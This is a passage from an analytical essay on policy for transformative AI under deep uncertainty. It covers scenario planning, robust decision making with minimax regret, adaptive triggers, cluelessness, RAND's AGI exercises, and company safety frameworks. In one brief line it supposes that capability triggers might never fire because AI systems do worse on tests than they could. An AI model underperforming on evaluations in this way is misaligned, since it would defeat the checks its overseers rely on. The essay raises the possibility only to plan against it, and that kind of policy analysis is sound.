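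A researcher whose comment appears on Marcus's blog suggests working out the thresholds first, because a probability matters only as far as it affects a particular decision. Both sides could accept this. Suppose a government puts the chance of transformation at 12% to 34%, as in the worked example. It should take a precaution that is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 5%, and reject one that is worthwhile only above 50%. It does not need a more exact figure for either decision. A threshold of 20% falls inside the range, so the government would have to decide on that precaution in some other way.

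## Deciding when no probability can be trusted

Governments sometimes have to act before anyone has a probability that all sides accept. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) call this deep uncertainty, meaning that the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model of how events are connected, the probabilities, or how good or bad each outcome would be. All three are in dispute for machine intelligence. Economists and AI specialists disagree widely about the effect capable machines will have on growth, estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from about 0.1% to more than 80%, and people who imagine the same future of merging minds disagree about whether it would be good.

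Planners facing such disputes can start with the policies they are choosing between instead of a forecast. They ask how each policy would turn out in many different futures and look for one that does reasonably well in nearly all of them.

### Scenario planning

strategy+business traces scenario planning to the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn, a young defence analyst at RAND, began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. The oil company Shell set up a long-term planning activity based on Kahn's method in 1965, according to Cabanes, Roger and Doganova (2023), in *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*. Pierre Wack, a former magazine editor with an interest in Eastern mysticism, developed the method there with his colleague Newland, as the Harvard Business Review (2013) recounts.

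Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, wrote that forecasts worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that errors became more frequent and sometimes dramatic from the early 1970s. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) explains that forecasters usually assume tomorrow will be much like today, so their forecasts fail during major changes, when a company needs them most.

The usual procedure, as Lempert and colleagues describe it, runs as follows:

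1. Name the decision that the scenarios are meant to help with.
2. List the outside forces that could make the decision turn out well or badly.
3. Rank the forces by how important and how uncertain they are, and keep the few at the top.
4. Write a consistent story for each main combination of those forces, usually three or four stories in all.
5. Test the possible policies against every story.
6. Choose early signs that would show which story is coming true.

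A ministry planning for AI might consider whether AI improves quickly or slowly and whether one company or many have the best systems, which gives four scenarios. The ministry doesn't have to say how likely each scenario is, only what it would do in each.

Shell is the standard success story for scenario planning, but so many companies wrote scenarios that some were bound to resemble what happened. Shell's planners had to some extent imagined the 1973 oil shock beforehand, and its managers are said to have reacted more nimbly when oil prices collapsed in the 1980s because one of their scenarios had included a collapse. By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies reported using scenarios. If each wrote three, there were more than 1,100 scenarios.

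### What the experiments found

Controlled evidence on scenario planning is scarce. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found only three earlier experiments, all with students. Scenarios made people less confident in their forecasts in one experiment and more confident in another. A field study linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but strong companies may be more likely to use it.

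Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops in which transport experts judged real American investments, such as highways and ports, over a 30-year horizon. They assigned each expert at random to one scenario, then brought everyone together to compare results across scenarios. In the two workshops that measured confidence, most individual judgements changed but overall confidence did not. In the second, average confidence was 81.1% before and 81.4% after.

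The scenario an expert received did matter. In the second workshop, when experts changed their minds about an investment, 63% of the changes were in its favour if it was useful in their scenario, and 69% were against it if it was wasteful. The scenarios were assigned at random, so reading a single scenario can move experienced people toward or against an investment. That is a good reason not to give officials one AI scenario to read by itself, however carefully it was written.

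In the third workshop, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in 13 kinds of infrastructure. The share of answers favouring the least flexible way fell from 65% to 50%. This is some evidence that scenarios lead planners towards choices they can change later. But there was no control group, and the questionnaire stated how flexible each option was, so the wording or the day's discussion could have caused the shift. The significance test also treated the 351 answers as independent, although they came from only 27 people, and nobody knows whether the more flexible choices were better.

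Scenarios can also make forecasts worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, then divided the question into detailed scenarios and asked for the probability of each. These probabilities should have added up to 100%, but Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that they came to 158% on average, and to 209% among the open-minded experts who were usually the better forecasters. Even after these open-minded experts adjusted their figures to add up to 100%, they were less accurate than before. An evaluator should therefore settle on any probabilities before reading the scenarios, and use the scenarios only to test policies.

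Some organisations write good scenarios and then ignore them. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of NASA's Johnson Space Center, where planners began work in 2005 on scenarios that allowed for commercial human spaceflight. The centre's leaders thought this unrealistic and in 2006 replaced the scenarios with their own, which assumed that the centre would keep its dominant role. SpaceX carried its first astronauts to the International Space Station in 2020. The centre did later adopt some ideas from the original exercise, including partnerships with industry. Chermack and colleagues also report on 24 large Australian companies that had to publish climate scenarios. Many treated the task as box-ticking, and only some could point to a concrete change in practice.

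### Searching for the futures in which a policy fails

Three or four stories cannot cover the future, and Lempert and colleagues call any choice of so few ultimately arbitrary. Their own method, robust decision making, uses a computer to examine anything from hundreds to millions of futures:

1. People who disagree list the actions available, the things they cannot control, the ways these might combine to produce outcomes, and the standards by which each of them would judge the outcomes.
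2. Somebody proposes a policy.
3. The computer calculates how well that policy and its rivals do under a great many combinations of assumptions.
4. The computer then searches for the futures in which the proposed policy does worst compared with its rivals.
5. The planners amend the policy to deal with those futures and run it again, until the only failures left are ones they are willing to risk.

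To compare policies, they use regret, an idea from the statistician L. J. Savage:

regret of a policy in a given future = result of the best policy for that future − result of this policy

If the best policy would have produced 80 and the chosen one produces 60, the regret is 20. A robust policy has small regret across many futures and by several people's standards. Savage's own rule was to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

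Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. They first tried fixed policies, from staying on the present course to a crash effort, and found none that was robust. Next they tried environmental milestones and had the computer find the future in which these did worst. Their final policy sets ten-year milestones and adjusts its measures every year to reach them, but relaxes if the cost gets too high. It did well in a wide range of futures by four standards. They then asked colleagues to invent surprises, added these to the model, and tested the policy again. It still failed in a few futures, and they spelled out the bet a government would make by ignoring those futures. They did not offer the result as practical advice, because the model was simple and the RAND staff who judged it were standing in for the real parties.

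### Plans that change when something happens

The winning policy in that demonstration was adaptive, meaning that it included rules, set in advance, for how it would change as events unfolded. An adaptive plan usually combines steps that make a good future more likely, steps that limit the damage in a bad one, and signposts that show when to change course.

Sarma and colleagues recommend plans of this kind for AI. They partly accept the common argument that governments should prepare for early AGI because too little preparation would be worse than too much. But they point out that too much preparation also does harm, which is easy to overlook. Rules written too early can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. Taken to an extreme, the argument would also justify almost any amount of spending. They therefore separate investments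 that are worth making on any timeline, such as hiring experts and learning to test AI systems, from policies that make sense only if AGI comes early or only if it comes late. They give each policy in the second group a trigger that matches the stage of change it deals with.

| Policy | What should set it off | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures | A demonstrated capability, before release | A system that can help design a pathogen is a danger as soon as it exists |
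| Help for displaced workers | Measured changes in jobs, wages and productivity | These can be observed, but benefit and retraining systems take years to build and must exist already |
| Support for research and skills | Nothing, because it should be continuous | Stopping and starting wastes the investment |

Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue about what they mean once AI crosses them, and the right response depends on the circumstances. They add that AI has already passed several remarkable milestones without any dramatic change in policy. Their warning signs for people who expect slow progress, such as AI automating more than half of AI research, are meant to prompt only a review.

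That history can also support the opposite advice. Governments may have done so little after each milestone partly because they had promised nothing. One compromise would be to require the review and set a deadline for announcing a decision, but leave the decision itself open.

A trigger also has to leave enough time to prepare. Suppose a government needs 12 months to prepare for AI that can complete tasks of 160 working hours, and the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months. Twelve months allows three doublings, so the government should set the trigger at 160/2³ = 20 hours. If progress then speeds up to one doubling every two months, the same trigger gives only six months' warning. A lower trigger would give more time but cause more false alarms.

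Someone must also be able to tell when AI has reached the trigger. AI companies can best measure how much of their research AI does, but each has reasons to keep the figure private, such as competition and fear of regulation. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the companies may have to agree on common measurements, or the government may have to arrange such an agreement.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A government is choosing among three policies and considers two futures, in which AI changes society either slowly or quickly. Higher payoffs are better.

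| Policy | Payoff if slow | Payoff if fast | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Prepare at full cost | 60 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Monitor and act on triggers | 90 | 60 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

Monitoring is not the best policy in either future, but it has the smallest maximum regret, so Savage's rule selects it.

Maximizing expected value usually leads to the same choice. If p is the probability of the fast future, doing nothing is worth 100 − 100p on average, full preparation 60 + 20p, and monitoring 90 − 30p. Monitoring beats doing nothing when p is above 1/7, or about 14%, and beats full preparation when p is below 60%. So a government whose experts say 20%, 35% and 55% can choose monitoring without deciding which of them is right.

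Nearly all of the final 12% to 34% range from the earlier worked update lies between those limits. At 12%, doing nothing would be better, but only by 1.6 points, whereas at 34% monitoring would be better by nearly 14 points.

### The future that nobody listed

The ranking changes if we add a third future in which the triggers never fire. This could happen because the decisive advance takes place inside one company within weeks, or because the AI systems do worse on tests than they could. Doing nothing and monitoring are then both worth 0, and full preparation is worth 50. Monitoring has a regret of 50 in this future, so its maximum regret rises from 20 to 50. The maximum regret for full preparation stays at 40, which is now the lowest.

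The first two futures are unchanged, and the government would have chosen differently only because somebody thought of a third. The main objection to robust decision making is that a policy is robust only to the futures its planners considered. Lempert and colleagues agree that the method is most vulnerable when the collection of futures is not diverse enough. Planners can't solve this problem by adding a row for the catch-all hypothesis, because nobody can fill in its payoffs.

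They can, however, search harder for failures and amend the policy. Suppose the government keeps monitoring but also pays for some basic preparation without waiting for a trigger, and that this combination is worth 80 in the slow future, 65 in the fast one and 35 in the third. Its regrets are 20, 15 and 15, so its maximum regret is 20, half that of full preparation. A critic of monitoring has helped the government find a better policy than any on the original list. A fourth future might expose a weakness in this policy too, but each round of searching and amending removes a weakness that somebody could have foreseen.

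Another approach is to keep options open so that people can respond to kinds of surprise nobody foresaw. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should neither try to win a race to AGI nor try to slow it. They argue that it should instead put avoiding disaster first, whatever course development takes, and leave future leaders as many options as possible. A government that is unsure what to do can likewise prefer steps it can reverse, such as a reporting rule that it can repeal the next year if the rule turns out to be useless.

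But waiting can be irreversible too. A government that delays safety tests for a year can still introduce them, but it cannot recall a model that the developer has meanwhile let anyone download. Caution can also do permanent harm, since lifting a ban on a medical AI system does not bring back patients who died while the ban was in force. *Radical Optionality* makes the related point that building the capacity to govern AI well takes so long that a government may run out of time if it waits for certainty. Lempert and colleagues also warn that leaders sometimes pretend to be adaptive to pass a hard choice to somebody else.

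Making a step easy to reverse can also make it less effective. If two rival countries agree to slow AI development, each will trust the other more when withdrawing is difficult. An agreement that both can leave overnight may not change what either does. The rule "prefer the reversible step" is therefore useful only after someone has asked what each option, including waiting, would rule out.

### Why not just use expected value?

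Savage's rule ignores how likely each future is, which defenders of expected value can call a serious fault. In the example, adding the third future to the list switches the rule's choice from monitoring to full preparation, even if that future has a one-in-a-million chance. An expected-value calculation more sensibly takes the third future's probability into account. If the fast future has 30% of the remaining probability, full preparation overtakes monitoring only when the third future's probability exceeds about 23%.

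Adding a policy that the rule rejects can also change which of the other policies it selects. In the example with the first two futures, the government might consider a crash programme worth 10 in the slow future and 130 in the fast one. The programme's maximum regret is 90, so the rule rejects it. But it raises the best possible result in the fast future to 130, which raises monitoring's maximum regret to 70 and full preparation's to 50. The government would then switch from monitoring to full preparation.

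Lempert and colleagues know about such faults, which Savage had begun to list. They rely on argument among the participants instead of applying the rule mechanically, and they remove futures judged implausible on inspection. That helps, but removing a future amounts to giving it a probability of nearly zero. The method therefore still requires judgements about probability, though it postpones them and makes them easier to see.

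The case against relying on expected value alone is mainly about how people behave. Lempert and colleagues accept that expected value is the right standard when its assumptions hold. But when many parties with different interests must agree, each tends to choose probabilities that favour the policy it already wanted, and the discussion stalls. Asking in which futures each policy would fail gives them something to investigate together. Lempert and colleagues would introduce probabilities only after the analysis has narrowed the choice to a few policies and a few dangerous futures. The parties then only need to judge whether the third future is more or less than 23% likely, which is much easier than agreeing on an exact probability.

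### Cluelessness about the long run

Both approaches assume that people can say how good each result would be. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman gives a reason to doubt this. He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany sparing a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Most actions have effects like this, because small changes in what people do alter who meets whom and therefore who is born, and the differences multiply over the centuries. People can foresee only a tiny part of these effects. Lenman concludes that if the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, we have no idea which acts are right, and he counts this against moral theories based only on consequences.

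Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that remote effects can be set aside in some decisions but not in others. Helping a stranger across the road might lead to a future tyrant's birth, but not helping might do so just as easily. There is no reason to expect the remote effects to favour either choice, so they cancel out and the foreseeable benefit decides. Greaves thinks other cases are harder. A charity that saves children's lives also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this does good and that it does harm. Nobody knows how to weigh these arguments, and it would be arbitrary to assume that they balance.

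Policy on machine intelligence looks like one of the harder cases. If a government sets up a large programme to monitor AI, rivals may feel reassured or may conclude that a race has begun. Suppose such remote effects could add or subtract 1,000 from any payoff in the example. The government then cannot use differences of 10 or 20 points between policies to judge which is best overall. Searching through possible futures will not help, because the payoffs themselves are uncertain.

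A government can reply that it aims to meet its duties to its citizens and the next generation or two, not to do what is best for everyone who will ever live. It can foresee some effects over that period fairly well. Lenman's argument similarly leaves room for reasons that do not depend on total consequences. The reply will not satisfy people who want to do the most good over the whole future, such as the altruists in DiGiovanni's argument.

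Leaving the choice to later generations, who will know more, assumes that they will use their knowledge well, which is itself a guess about the long run. Cluelessness doesn't support inaction either, because doing nothing also has distant effects that nobody can foresee.

### What governments and companies have tried

RAND has been running scenario exercises about AI for American policymakers since at least 2025. In each "Day After AGI" exercise, which lasts about two hours, participants play members of the National Security Council's senior committee. A simulated National Security Advisor presents them with a crisis that also signals progress toward transformative AI, and they discuss what it means and agree on advice for the president. Girven, who helps lead the work, says its aim is to prepare policymakers rather than to predict what will happen.

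The results published so far are mainly lists of what to prepare. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reported on the first scenario in the series. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) recommended better early warning of biological threats, closer monitoring of how AI capabilities spread, and playbooks for using both. *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, June 2026) combined five such exercises with interviews to suggest what businesses and civil society could do where governments are too slow. These proposals are reasonable, but it is unknown whether officials who take part in the exercises would handle a real crisis better. RAND could learn something about this by giving half of a group of officials the exercise and the other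 half an ordinary briefing, then testing both halves on a new scenario.

Others want governments to prepare an option without yet deciding to use it. Employees of leading AI companies have called on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international agreement. IFP, a policy institute in Washington, examined their case in 2026. It found evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but thought that people understood much less about how far automation would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It still concluded that some preparation was justified. The same reasoning applies in the worked example, where a government can pay for basic preparation before it has a firm probability.

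AI companies have gone furthest in using triggers. Several have adopted safety frameworks that require stronger protections for a model once it reaches a specified dangerous capability. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to its new model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help to someone making a biological or similar weapon. The company had not established that the model had reached the specified capability, so it in effect treated doubt as the trigger. That is a sensible response to the difficulty of specifying thresholds, although the company also wrote the rule, ran the tests and judged the result.

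OpenAI also had a framework of this kind. It had correctly raised its danger rating for computer security before the break-in at Hugging Face, but that was not enough to contain the danger.
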